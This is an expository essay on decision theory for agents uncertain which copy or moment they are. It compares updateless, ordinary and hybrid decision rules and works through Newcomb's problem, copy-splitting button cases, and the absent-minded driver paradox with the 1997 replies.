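# Planning as if unsure which copy you are while updating on facts about the world

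## An agent that plans across its copies but updates on facts

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on things the agent does not know. Most of it assumes that the agent knows who it is and what time it is, but some agents are uncertain about their own place in the world as well as about the world itself. For example, a driver who forgets each motorway exit as soon as he has passed it cannot tell whether he is at the first exit or the second, and a program that runs in the same state on a thousand phones cannot tell which phone it is on.

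In one family of proposals, the agent chooses a single plan for all the copies or moments it might be, as if it had never learned which of them it is, but updates on ordinary facts as usual. We call this the hybrid design. Whether it gives good results, and whether an agent with this design would want to keep it, depends on details that only show up in worked cases, and describing those cases requires some vocabulary.

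### World facts and self-locating information

"The last train leaves at 23:40" is a world fact, because a person can state it without saying who she is or what time it is. "It is now 23:35" is self-locating information, which concerns who, where or when one is in the world. A traveller who has memorized the timetable but has no watch doesn't know whether to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) mentions the image of a map. World facts determine how to draw the map, and self-locating information determines where to put the "you are here" arrow.

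Self-locating information can concern who you are as well as where and when you are. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess. David Lewis went further and imagined two gods who know every fact about the world, though neither knows which of the two he is. If Lewis is right that this is possible, no set of facts about the world implies a piece of self-locating information.

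Self-locating beliefs and beliefs about the world also change differently when an agent learns. The standard rule, conditionalising, discards the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. This works well for facts whose truth never changes. In *Lewis on updating and self-location*, Schwarz quotes Lewis's example of a sleepless night: Lewis sees that it is just before midnight, turns out the light, and over the following hours comes to think that midnight has passed. Conditionalising cannot produce that change, because it never makes an agent less sure of something it was certain of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers broadly agree that the rule needs some amendment for self-locating beliefs, but they don't agree on which. So an agent that handles self-locating information by a separate rule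 is less odd than it may look.

A single observation often carries information both about the world and about which copy you are. A copy who sees a red lamp learns that somebody sees a red lamp, which is a fact about the world, and also that she is one of the people who see one, which is a fact about her place in it. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni (2024) distinguishes the two by defining a "world" through its objective properties alone and a "centred world" as a world plus a specification of which inhabitant is you. The hybrid design needs this distinction because it updates on what the observation implies about the world, then plans as if it didn't know which copy it was.

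### Policies, causes and evidence

An *instance* is one occasion on which the agent decides, whether as a copy, a time-slice or a simulation. A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation the agent might make. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes a policy as a mapping from sense inputs to actions. A policy is *ex ante optimal* if it is best in expectation, judged before the agent makes any of these observations.

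Suppose a walker puts the chance of rain at 30%. Grey mornings come before 90% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Carrying an umbrella costs her 1 unit of annoyance and a soaking costs 4. She has four policies if she doesn't randomise:

- carry it only on grey mornings, at an expected cost of 0.53
- always carry it, at 1
- never carry it, at 1.2
- carry it only on clear mornings, at 1.67

The policy "only on grey mornings" is ex ante optimal. She could also have skipped the planning and decided after looking out of the window. A grey sky raises the chance of rain to about 66%, so leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 2.6 and she takes it. A clear sky lowers the chance to about 5% and the expected loss to 0.2, so she leaves it at home. Both methods give the same behaviour, as they do in nearly all ordinary situations.

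They can differ when something else in the world depends on how the agent decides. In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already either put $1,000,000 in the opaque box or left it empty. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a version in which the chance that the opaque box is full is 0.75 if the agent takes only that box and 0.25 if it takes both.

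Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, given that it takes that act. The expected payoff is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both, so an agent that follows EDT takes one. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses by what this one act causes, and the act can't change whether the money is already in the box. If the chance of a full box is $p$, taking both yields an expected $1,000,000p + 1,000$ dollars and taking one yields $1,000,000p$, so an agent that follows CDT takes both.

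Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in what an agent assumes about its copies. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Under EDT, each copy expects the other to do whatever it does, so it compares 3 with 2 and cooperates. Under CDT, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed. It defects because that gets it 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. *Linked decisions* are decisions that an agent expects to match its own.

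Cooper and colleagues point out that, for a causal decision theorist, the best advance (ex ante) plan in Newcomb's problem depends on how early she makes it. If the predictor worked from her DNA at birth, no commitment she makes afterwards can cause the box to be full. They therefore judge advance plans evidentially, by everything that can be expected to go along with the plan, and the later cases do the same.

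### How many copies, and how likely

An agent that might be one of several copies also faces a question about probability. For example, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates one person, in Room 1. On tails, it creates two identical people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. The rooms look the same from inside. How confident should a person in one of these rooms be that the coin landed heads?

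*Thirding*, or the self-indication assumption (SIA), multiplies each world's prior probability by the number of instances in it that make the present observation. Heads gets ½ × 1 and tails gets ½ × 2, so her credence in heads is 1/3. *Double halving* rules out only the worlds in which nobody makes the present observation. Somebody sees a room like this whether the coin lands heads or tails, so neither world is ruled out and her credence in heads stays at ½. Double halving is also called minimal-reference-class SSA, after the self-sampling assumption, under which a person reasons as if she were drawn at random from some reference class of observers. In this version, the class contains only those who observe exactly what she does.

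The double halver is called "double" because she assigns ½ to heads both before and after she opens the door and reads "Room 1". Her probability doesn't change because each world has exactly one person who reads that. The thirder moves up from 1/3 to ½. An older kind of halver also starts at ½ but divides the tails half evenly between the two rooms, so she ends at 2/3 (½ divided by ¾).

In more complicated cases, the number of instances depends on what the agent does. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives general definitions for these cases. Thirding divides by the expected number of visits to the decision, and double halving divides by the probability of at least one visit. If an agent's policy makes it decide once or twice with equal probability, thirding assigns probability 1/3 to "once" and double halving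 assigns 1/2.

An agent's bets alone don't show which of these rules it follows. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, observes that an evidential decision theorist who halves generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who thirds. The way of counting copies and the way of choosing acts therefore have to be specified together.

### Three decision rules

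Let $w$ range over possible worlds, each of which fixes every fact about the world except those that depend on the agent's choices. Let $P(w)$ be the agent's prior probability for $w$, and let $U(w,\pi)$ be how much the agent values the outcome in $w$ if every instance follows policy $\pi$. The agent now observes $o$.

The *fully updateless agent* finds the ex ante optimal policy and does whatever it prescribes for $o$:

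$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_w P(w)\, U(w,\pi).$$

The observation appears nowhere in the sum. The agent uses it only at the end, to look up which line of the policy applies.

The *ordinary agent* updates on everything and then picks an act:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{w,\,i} C(w,i \mid o)\, V(w,i,a).$$

Here $i$ runs over the instances in $w$ that observe $o$. $C(w,i\mid o)$ is the agent's credence that $w$ is the actual world and it is instance $i$, and $V(w,i,a)$ is the value of doing $a$ in that case. A rule such as thirding determines $C$, and a choice between CDT and EDT determines $V$.

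The *hybrid agent* starts from the world fact $E_o$, "someone makes observation $o$". It sets $P(w \mid E_o)$ to zero wherever $E_o$ is false and rescales the rest, which is double halving. Then it plans for several instances at once, and it can do so in two ways. In the *narrow version* it chooses one action, or one lottery over actions, for all instances with exactly its present observation, and holds the rest of the policy fixed:

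$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_w P(w \mid E_o)\, U(w,\pi_{o\mapsto\alpha}),$$

where $\pi_{o\mapsto\alpha}$ is the existing policy with its line for $o$ replaced by $\alpha$. Tewolde and colleagues define this combination formally, as EDT with "generalized double halving". In the *wide version* the agent also plans for instances whose self-locating information differs from its own:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_w P(w \mid E_o)\, U(w,\pi).$$

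"Narrow" and "wide" are working labels coined for this text; nobody should expect to find them in the literature.

The wide version differs from the fully updateless rule only in weighting worlds by $P(w\mid E_o)$ instead of $P(w)$. The narrow version uses the same weights as the wide version but lets less of the policy vary. If what the agent does on seeing $o$ makes no difference in worlds where nobody sees $o$, dropping those worlds doesn't change the ranking of its options at $o$. The proof about Sleeping Beauty's bets builds on this fact.

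The wide version has a problem that the narrow one avoids. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues study, what the agent does at $o$ cannot change the chance that it reaches $o$, but a whole policy can. For example, the policy might tell one copy to switch off the lamp that another copy would have seen, and then $E_o$ itself depends on the plan. The wide agent therefore has to decide which worlds remain after updating before it starts planning.

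### The letters A and B

A small case from the discussion of EDT shows what the two versions do. A machine splits a person into two copies, A and B, who then live separate lives. Each has a button. If A presses theirs, A loses $1 and B gains $2. B's button does nothing.

Suppose at first that neither copy knows which one she is. A self-interested copy who follows EDT reasons that if she presses, the other presses too. She has an even chance of being the one who loses $1 and the one who gains $2, so pressing is worth ½(−1) + ½(2) = $0.50 to her. A self-interested copy who follows CDT holds the other's act fixed. If she is A her press costs her $1, and if she is B it does nothing, so pressing is worth −$0.50. (If she cares about both copies' money, the same causal sum comes out at +$0.50 and she presses.)

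Now a screen shows each copy her letter. Everyone knew beforehand that one copy would see "A" and the other "B", so the letters rule out no possible worlds. All the new information is self-locating, so the hybrid's first step, updating on facts about the world, changes nothing. The narrow and wide versions differ in whom the copy who sees "A" then plans for. In the narrow version, she plans only for copies who see "A", which means only herself. In the wide version, she plans as if she hadn't seen her letter and chooses instructions for both copies.

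Her values matter as much as the version. Armstrong notes that two nationalists can share the motto "my country right or wrong" and want opposite things, because "my" refers to a different country for each. Self-interest is ambiguous in the same way. A copy might care about *her own* money, whichever copy she is, or about copy A's money in particular.

| What the copy who sees "A" cares about | Narrow version | Wide version |
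|---|---|---|
| Both copies' money equally | −1 + 2 = +$1, press | −1 + 2 = +$1, press |
| Her own money, whoever she is | −$1, don't press | ½(−1) + ½(2) = +$0.50, press |
| The money of copy A in particular | −$1, don't press | −$1, don't press |

In the middle row, the wide agent's $U$ has to average over the people she might be, because no single copy's bank balance can serve as $U$.

Suppose she cares partly about the other copy, so that a dollar to it is worth $\lambda$ of a dollar to herself. In the narrow version, pressing on "A" is worth $-1 + 2\lambda$, so she presses when $\lambda$ exceeds ½. In the wide version, it is worth $\frac{1}{2}(-1 + 2\lambda) + \frac{1}{2}(2 - \lambda) = \frac{1}{2}(1 + \lambda)$, which is positive even when she doesn't care about the other copy at all. The versions disagree when $\lambda$ is below ½ and agree above it.

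The wide version can be described as either a rule of choice or a change of values. Two self-interested strangers could reach the same behaviour through a bargain in which each agrees to value the other's welfare. Copies are unusually well placed to strike that bargain, because until a moment ago neither knew which side of it she would be on. The two descriptions imply the same behaviour, and the case gives no reason to prefer either.

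### Why treat the two kinds of information differently

Forgetting and copying give an agent a reason to plan jointly. Suppose two copies are in identical rooms, each with a left door and a right door, and they win $100 if they choose different doors. If both copies reason their way to "left", they win nothing, and the same is true of "right". If each tosses a coin, they win half the time, for an expected $50, but an agent can see this advantage only by considering both copies together.

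Tewolde and colleagues give practical versions of this. A recommendation system that runs separately on many phones to learn what people like should randomise, because a fixed choice would show every user the same thing. They also describe a driving assistant that takes over after a driver's serious errors but is not allowed to store data about the driver, and an AI system that another agent simulates to check whether the system can be trusted. In each case, instances of one agent lack information that other instances have, and somebody has to choose what they will all do.

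On the other hand, it seems an agent should respond to evidence about the world. If the coin has landed heads, it is unclear why the agent should give up anything for the sake of what would have happened on tails. DiGiovanni objects that the world where the coin landed otherwise doesn't exist, so someone who still has a decision to make has no reason to decide as though it might. The hybrid agent accepts this argument about coins but still plans across its copies, because they exist, unlike the counterpart who would have seen tails.

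It is slightly unfair to say that a fully updateless agent ignores the evidence. In the comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that such an agent learns perfectly well, because it responds to each piece of news as its earlier self would have wanted. He is correct, since the best advance policy in the umbrella case depends on what the sky looks like. Soto answers that the quality of the whole policy then depends on the prior, and that agents who committed themselves early, on poor priors, may do badly and may fail to coordinate with one another. An agent that updates on facts about the world has at least some protection against its own early ignorance.

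The hybrid also faces an objection from people who favor updating. DiGiovanni argues that an agent should form its beliefs, including its beliefs about which copies exist, by principles of evidence. He thinks it is backwards to choose double halving because it works well with EDT. On that approach, he argues, a person unsure between CDT and EDT would also have to be unsure how to count copies, and her count might also change with how much she cared about other people. Defenders of the hybrid can answer that $P(w\mid E_o)$ is an input to a plan and need not be anyone's considered opinion about where she is. But the agent would then have one set of probabilities for acting and may have another for believing.

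### Two senses of "stable"

In one sense, an agent design is stable if the agent would not wish to replace it. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Wei Dai, one of the inventors of updateless decision theory, asks whether an agent that could rewrite itself to use any decision theory would keep the one it has. He calls this "self-endorsement". Self-endorsement requires more than never abandoning a plan. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees what she will do later and makes only plans she will carry out, so she never abandons one, but she might still give something up to become a different kind of chooser.

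In the letters example, a self-interested agent with the narrow design knows before the screens light up that she won't press if she sees "A". A commitment to press would be worth $0.50 to her in expectation, so she would take a pill that made her keep it. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz defines Dynamic Consistency as the principle that an agent can rationally settle on a plan in advance exactly when it can rationally carry the plan out. He suggests that one might expect this of agents whose basic desires are about the world and not their own position in it. In this example, an agent who values both copies' money equally satisfies the principle, unlike one who values only her own.

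An agent that faces ruin unless it rewrites itself will want to do so, whatever rule it started with, so wanting to change doesn't always count against a design. A commenter on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests a narrower test, which an agent fails if it regrets the decisions that follow from foreseeable changes in what it knows during normal operation. A fully updateless agent passes almost trivially, because it already does what its prior self would have chosen. Another commenter there concludes that theories that fail are a waste of time to study, since an AI would not keep them for long.

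In the other sense, a design is stable if the line between self-locating information and world facts doesn't move. Printing a random serial number on each copy's wrist can move it, even though this changes neither the choice nor the payoffs. "I am in the red room" is self-locating, but "the copy numbered 4071 is in the red room" is a world fact, and the copy who reads 4071 on her wrist will condition on it. By contrast, in a universe so large that every possible observation is made by some copy, "someone makes this observation" rules out nothing.

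There is a similar dispute about the line between calculation and observation. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one participant proposes that agents should update on the results of their own calculations and be updateless about what they observe. Soto objects, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, that no sharp boundary separates the two. The reply is that a designer can specify one by fixing a prior and an observation channel and treating everything the agent works out internally as calculation. A defender of the hybrid could likewise write down a precise definition of $E_o$ and have the agent use it, but the agent could still act differently in two situations that differ only by a number on a wrist.

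## The absent-minded driver

A man sits in a bar and plans his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the motorway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both exits, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. He knows that the two junctions will look the same to him, and that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the case in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* and called it a paradox, because the driver seems to gain a reason to drop his plan as soon as he starts to carry it out.

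The driver at the first junction and the driver at the second are two instances of one agent, but they needn't be the same forgetful person. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older reading, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose many members share the same interests and act on the same instructions. Copies of a program fit that reading well.

### The plan he makes in the bar

If the driver can't randomise, he can either always exit, which is worth 0, or always continue, which is worth 1, so he should continue and sleep in the motel. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these plans doesn't help, since the average is between 0 and 1. But if he tosses a coin at each junction, he averages 1.25, because he turns off too early half the time, gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time.

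More generally, suppose he continues with probability $p$ at each junction. He gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope is $4 - 6p$, so the best $p$ is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Randomising helps only because the same observation can recur within one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent who never meets the same observation twice on one path can always do as well without randomising.

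A driver with full memory would get 4. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a player loses by forgetting by dividing what he would get with full memory by what he gets without it. For this driver the ratio is 3.

This problem is not difficult for the hybrid agent of the previous section. "Someone is at a junction" is true however the trip goes, so it rules out no worlds and there is nothing to update on. The driver observes the same thing at every junction, so planning for instances with exactly his observation is the same as planning for all of them. The narrow version, the wide version and the fully updateless agent all maximise $4p - 3p^2$ and continue with probability 2/3. The difficulty arises for an agent that forms a belief about where it is and then reconsiders.

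### What he thinks at the junction

A driver who can't randomise has decided to continue at every junction. When he reaches one, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, since he always continues. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while his plan is worth 1. So he wants to exit, although his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing: he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. If he then reflects that he would have exited last time too, he concludes that this must be the first junction and that he should continue after all. The original reasoning then applies again, and he wants to exit.

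Randomising doesn't remove the problem. Under the plan $p = 2/3$, the driver always visits the first junction and visits the second two times in three. Thirding weights the junctions in the proportion 1 to 2/3, which gives a probability of 0.6 that he is at the first. Call this probability $\alpha$. Suppose he thinks that whatever $p$ he settles on now will also govern any later junction. The trip then looks to be worth

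$$\alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p),$$

because a driver already at the second junction gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing. The best choice is $p = (7\alpha - 3)/(6\alpha)$, or zero if that is negative. With $\alpha = 0.6$ this comes to 1/3. Switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expectation from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet a driver who followed $p = 1/3$ from the start would average only 1.

We can look for a $p$ that this driver would not want to revise. His belief has to match his behaviour, so $\alpha = 1/(1+p)$. Substituting gives $6p = 4 - 3p$, so $p = 4/9$. He exits with probability 5/9, and the plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19. In the bar, he would pay up to 4/27 for a device that held him to $p = 2/3$, so he would not choose to keep his own way of deciding.

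Now suppose the driver uses CDT with thirding. He thinks he controls only the present turn, and that at any other junction he continues with probability 2/3 as planned. Exiting is worth 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction, because he then gets home a third of the time and otherwise ends up at the motel. It is worth 1 at the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

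The driver's beliefs matter as much as his view of control. Piccione and Rubinstein also define beliefs of the double-halving kind, under which each possible trip keeps its original probability however many junctions it contains. A driver following $p = 2/3$ then assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first junction. If he changes only the present act, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so he abandons the plan in the opposite direction, by continuing. The other combinations of beliefs and control give the following results.

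| What he thinks he controls | Beliefs | $p$ he settles on | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| This turn only | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| This turn only | Double halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Both turns, belief about place held fixed | Thirding | 4/9 | 1.185 |
| Both turns, beliefs adjusted to the $p$ he considers | Thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Both turns, beliefs adjusted to the $p$ he considers | Double halving | 2/3 | 1.333 |

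A thirder who thinks his decision sets both turns wrongly counts the long trips twice. His beliefs already give extra weight to trips that pass two junctions, because each such trip gives him two chances to find himself at a junction. He then credits his decision at each junction with the effect of both turns.

Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox depends on thirding and disappears for halvers. Piccione and Rubinstein thought that the choice of beliefs made no difference to the paradox. Both views can be right, depending on what the halver holds fixed. If he fixes his belief at 2/3 and then picks a $p$ for both turns, the formula above gives 5/12 and the paradox returns. If he lets the probability of each trip vary with the $p$ he is considering, the value at the junction is again $4p - 3p^2$.

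Even a thirder who keeps to the plan values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at the junction. Once the trip had started, he would refuse 4/3 to abandon it, though he would have called that offer fair in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) report this puzzle from Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics.

*The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, shows that such a shift can be sensible. In it, a traveller has a 1/2 chance of ending the journey at A after one stop, and a 1/4 chance each of ending at B or C after two. At each stop he can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if he ends at C. At the start, a ticket is a bad buy because it returns only $25 on average. But at a stop he can't identify, thirding puts the chance of C at 1/3, so a ticket looks worth $33.33 and he buys. Buying at every stop makes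 $5 per journey on average, because the expected gain from tickets bought at the second stop outweighs the expected loss from those bought at the first. His changed probability is therefore right for deciding whether to buy a ticket at a stop, though it would be a mistake to use it unadjusted for a question about whole journeys.

### The replies of 1997

The journal that published the case printed several replies alongside it. Most of them endorse $p = 2/3$ and disagree about why.

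Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver considers different things in the bar and on the road, but deny that this is inconsistent. On their account, a driver at one junction decides only what he does there, knowing that the same reasoning will apply at the other. If several plans fit this reasoning, he can choose among them only before he leaves. This is the calculation in which both acts came out at 1.6, which Piccione and Rubinstein had already given as one option among others.

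They objected to its being the only option. In their reply they ask what "mysterious psychic process" convinces the driver that a change of mind now is a one-off, when he will soon be in an identical situation. This is a fair question, and it is the same dispute as the one between CDT and EDT. But a driver who believes that his choices at the two junctions match has to apply that belief to past choices as well, and the driver who settles on 4/9 applies it only to future ones. If he would exit more often now, he would also have exited more often at the first junction, and would have been less likely to reach the second.

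Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, thinks that a properly described problem never puts the same unrecognised decision twice on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If they continue with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected payoff is $2p + 2q - 3pq$. The only equilibrium in which both use the same probability has $p = q = 2/3$. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because the agent who continues goes first half the time. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver can't achieve this, because he can't be a different agent at each junction, and they doubt that anybody would think of the drive this way. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, observes that Gilboa's argument is essentially the same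 as that of Aumann and colleagues. He rejects the assumption, common in the debate, that there is one correct way to model what a forgetful agent perceives.

Joseph Halpern proposed that the driver reconsiders only at the first junction. Then $\alpha = 1$, and the formula for the revised plan gives 2/3. The rationale might be that a driver who wants to change his plan can infer that he hasn't had the chance before. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that he should then also draw an inference from *not* wanting to change it, and that a driver who doesn't want to change his plan has no evidence that he is at the first junction.

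Pierpaolo Battigalli's answer, in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), is that an agent who reconsiders must expect to follow the original plan at every later point the plan could lead to, because she will see no sign there that she has deviated. Piccione and Rubinstein agree for some teams but not in general. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report but remember what she decided to do about it.

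Piccione and Rubinstein add a version with a computer. At each junction, a program computes the rational lottery and offers the driver a choice. He can type Y to carry out the result, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some stated probability $p^*$ from then on. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier junction. By thirding, N looks better for every $p^*$ strictly between 0 and 2/3. The only recommendation he would never want to override is the self-consistent one, which is to exit with probability 5/9. The reply mistakenly has "continue" instead of "exit" here, but a driver who continued with probability 5/9 would want to revise it to 7/18.

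The computer version makes the temptation vivid, but the driver is tempted only if he assumes that he typed Y before and might type N now. An agent choosing one answer for both junctions compares $V(p^*)$ with 4/3 and types Y. Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they had no settled view on which principle of reasoning at the junction should be given up.

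### Why the best plan passes the causal test

Exiting and continuing both came out at 1.6, which follows from a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any finite problem of this kind, every ex ante optimal policy is consistent with CDT plus thirding.

To state this precisely, let $h$ range over the moments at which the agent might have to act. Let $P(h)$ be the probability that the agent reaches $h$ under policy $\pi$, and let $Q(h,a)$ be the expected payoff of doing $a$ at $h$ and following $\pi$ everywhere else. For an observation $o$, let $F(o)$ be the sum of $P(h)$ over all moments with that observation, which is the expected number of visits. A causal thirder who observes $o$ values the act $a$ at

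$$\mathrm{EU}(a \mid o) = \sum_{h \text{ with } o} \frac{P(h)}{F(o)}\, Q(h,a).$$

By the theorem, if $\pi$ is ex ante optimal and the agent can reach $o$ under it, then every act to which $\pi$ gives positive probability at $o$ maximises this quantity.

The proof looks at a small change in the policy. Imagine for a moment that the agent could set its probabilities separately at each $h$. Raising the probability of $a$ at one $h$ changes the advance value at the rate $P(h)\,Q(h,a)$. In fact the agent has to treat all moments with observation $o$ alike, so the effects add up, and their sum is $F(o) \times \mathrm{EU}(a \mid o)$. Now suppose the policy sometimes does $a$ at $o$ although $a'$ has a higher causal value. Move a small probability $\varepsilon$ from $a$ to $a'$. The advance value changes by

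$$\varepsilon\, F(o)\,\big[\mathrm{EU}(a' \mid o) - \mathrm{EU}(a \mid o)\big]$$

plus terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ this is positive, so the policy wasn't optimal.

The driver's numbers show the cancellation. If the driver continues with probability $c_1$ at the first turn and $c_2$ at the second, the trip is worth $4c_1 - 3c_1c_2$. The slopes in $c_1$ and $c_2$ are $4 - 3c_2$ and $-3c_1$. When both probabilities equal $p$, these sum to $4 - 6p$, the slope of $V$. The causal thirder considers one turn at a time and weights each by how often it comes up, and so gets the right direction of improvement for the joint plan.

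The theorem requires the agent's possible observations to sort the moments into non-overlapping groups, so that if one moment seems possible from another, the reverse also holds. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who breaks this condition because he would know where he was at the first junction but wouldn't be sure at the second. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the condition and constructs a case in which the best advance plan fails the test.

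### Plans that pass the test and are still bad

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose the driver's payoffs are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the end of the road. A plan to continue with probability $p$ at each junction is then worth $1 - p + 2p^2$, so the best plan is always to continue, which is worth 2. A driver who plans always to exit is certain, when he reaches a junction, that it is the first. Exiting gets him 1. If he continues just this once, he expects to exit at the next junction and get 0. He therefore keeps to his plan, even though it is worth half as much as the best one.

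Continuing with probability 1/4 also passes the causal thirder's test, and is worse still. The driver is then at the first junction with probability 0.8, and exiting and continuing are both worth 0.8 to him. The plan is worth 0.875, the lowest value for any $p$. It passes because the slope of the plan's value as a function of $p$ is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

The driver's rising valuation of the trip also creates a trap under the original payoffs. Suppose that at every junction someone offers him 1.5 to abandon the trip. Accepting gives him 1.5, while a policy of refusing and continuing with probability 2/3 has an expected payoff of 4/3. But a driver with that policy values the trip at 1.6 whenever he gets the offer, so he refuses every time.

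The narrow hybrid avoids all these traps because it picks the best whole lottery for the shared observation. But it can get stuck too when an agent has several different observations. Tewolde and colleagues give a game with one observation at which the agent chooses L, C or R, and another at which it chooses X or Y. The agent can meet the L/C/R observation twice. If $l$, $r$, $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of choosing L, R, X and Y, a policy is worth $5lrx + ry$. "Always R, then Y" is worth 1, and changing the choice at either observation alone doesn't improve it. Mixing L and R equally and then choosing X is worth 1.25, but an agent starting from "always R, then Y" can only find this policy by changing its choices at both observations together.

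According to Tewolde and colleagues, every ex ante optimal policy passes the test of EDT with double halving, and every policy that passes that test also passes the test of CDT with thirding. Neither converse holds in general.

### News about the second exit

So far the driver has had no facts about the world to learn. Suppose that before he reaches the motorway, he learns from a reliable report that the second exit will get him only 2 tonight instead of 4, and he remembers this at both junctions. The value of a plan becomes $2p(1-p) + p^2 = 2p - p^2$, which is highest at $p = 1$. He should therefore continue past both exits to the motel, for a payoff of 1. If he kept the old plan of $p = 2/3$, his expected payoff would be 8/9.

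Updating on the report can't conflict with the plan he would have made beforehand. Say he originally thought the two payoffs equally likely and knew a report was coming. A full policy has one probability, $p_4$, for a report of 4 and another, $p_2$, for a report of 2, and its value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(4p_4 - 3p_4^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p_2 - p_2^2).$$

The two halves share no variable, because both instances know the report and nothing the driver does after one report affects what he gets after the other. He can maximise each half separately, so waiting for the report and then planning gives the same answer as planning for both reports in advance. The best policy is worth 7/6, compared with 9/8 for the best policy that ignores the report.

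A game from Battigalli shows what happens when one instance knows a fact that a later instance has forgotten. A woman can take 3 and stop, or receive 2 and play on. If she plays on, she sees a coin land on "left" or "right". She can then keep her 2 or stake it on naming the side, but she forgets how the coin landed before she names it. She ends up with 5 if she correctly names left, 6 if she correctly names right, and nothing if she is wrong. The best plan is to play on, keep the 2 after left, stake it after right, and always name right. Its expected payoff is ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4.

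Gimbert and colleagues call this kind of forgetting "signal loss" in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020). The two versions of the hybrid differ when it occurs. Suppose the coin lands left and the woman updates on that.

- In the narrow version she holds the rest of the policy fixed, including "name right". Staking her 2 would lose it, so she keeps it, as planned.
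- In the wide version she plans afresh for every instance in the worlds that remain. All of them are left worlds, so her best plan is to stake the 2 and name left, for 5. She stakes it. But the instance that has to name a side doesn't know about left, makes its own plan, and names right.

The wide agent therefore gets 0 after left and 6 after right, an average of 3. That is 1 less than the original plan gives, and no more than she would have got by declining to play. She does worse because she uses a fact to plan for an instance that doesn't have it. Her approach would work if she could pass on her conclusion, like the officer in the field, but the game doesn't allow this.

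Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, consider a similar game and reject the tempting switch for the related reason that an agent who changed plans after only one side of the coin would act differently in two situations it can't tell apart. They also point out that the narrow agent's safe behaviour depends on knowing the rest of the policy. If the two sides of the coin had identical payoffs, naming left and naming right would be equally good plans. An agent that forgot which plan it had chosen could not work it out again, and might prudently decline to stake anything.

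### What the plan costs to compute

The driver's best plan took one line of calculus to find, but larger problems of this kind are hard. The probability of any outcome is a product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it, so the value of a policy is a polynomial in those probabilities, of degree at most the number of decisions on the longest path. Conversely, Tewolde and colleagues show that for any polynomial in such probabilities, one can construct a forgetful decision problem whose value is that polynomial. Finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is therefore as general a task as maximizing a polynomial.

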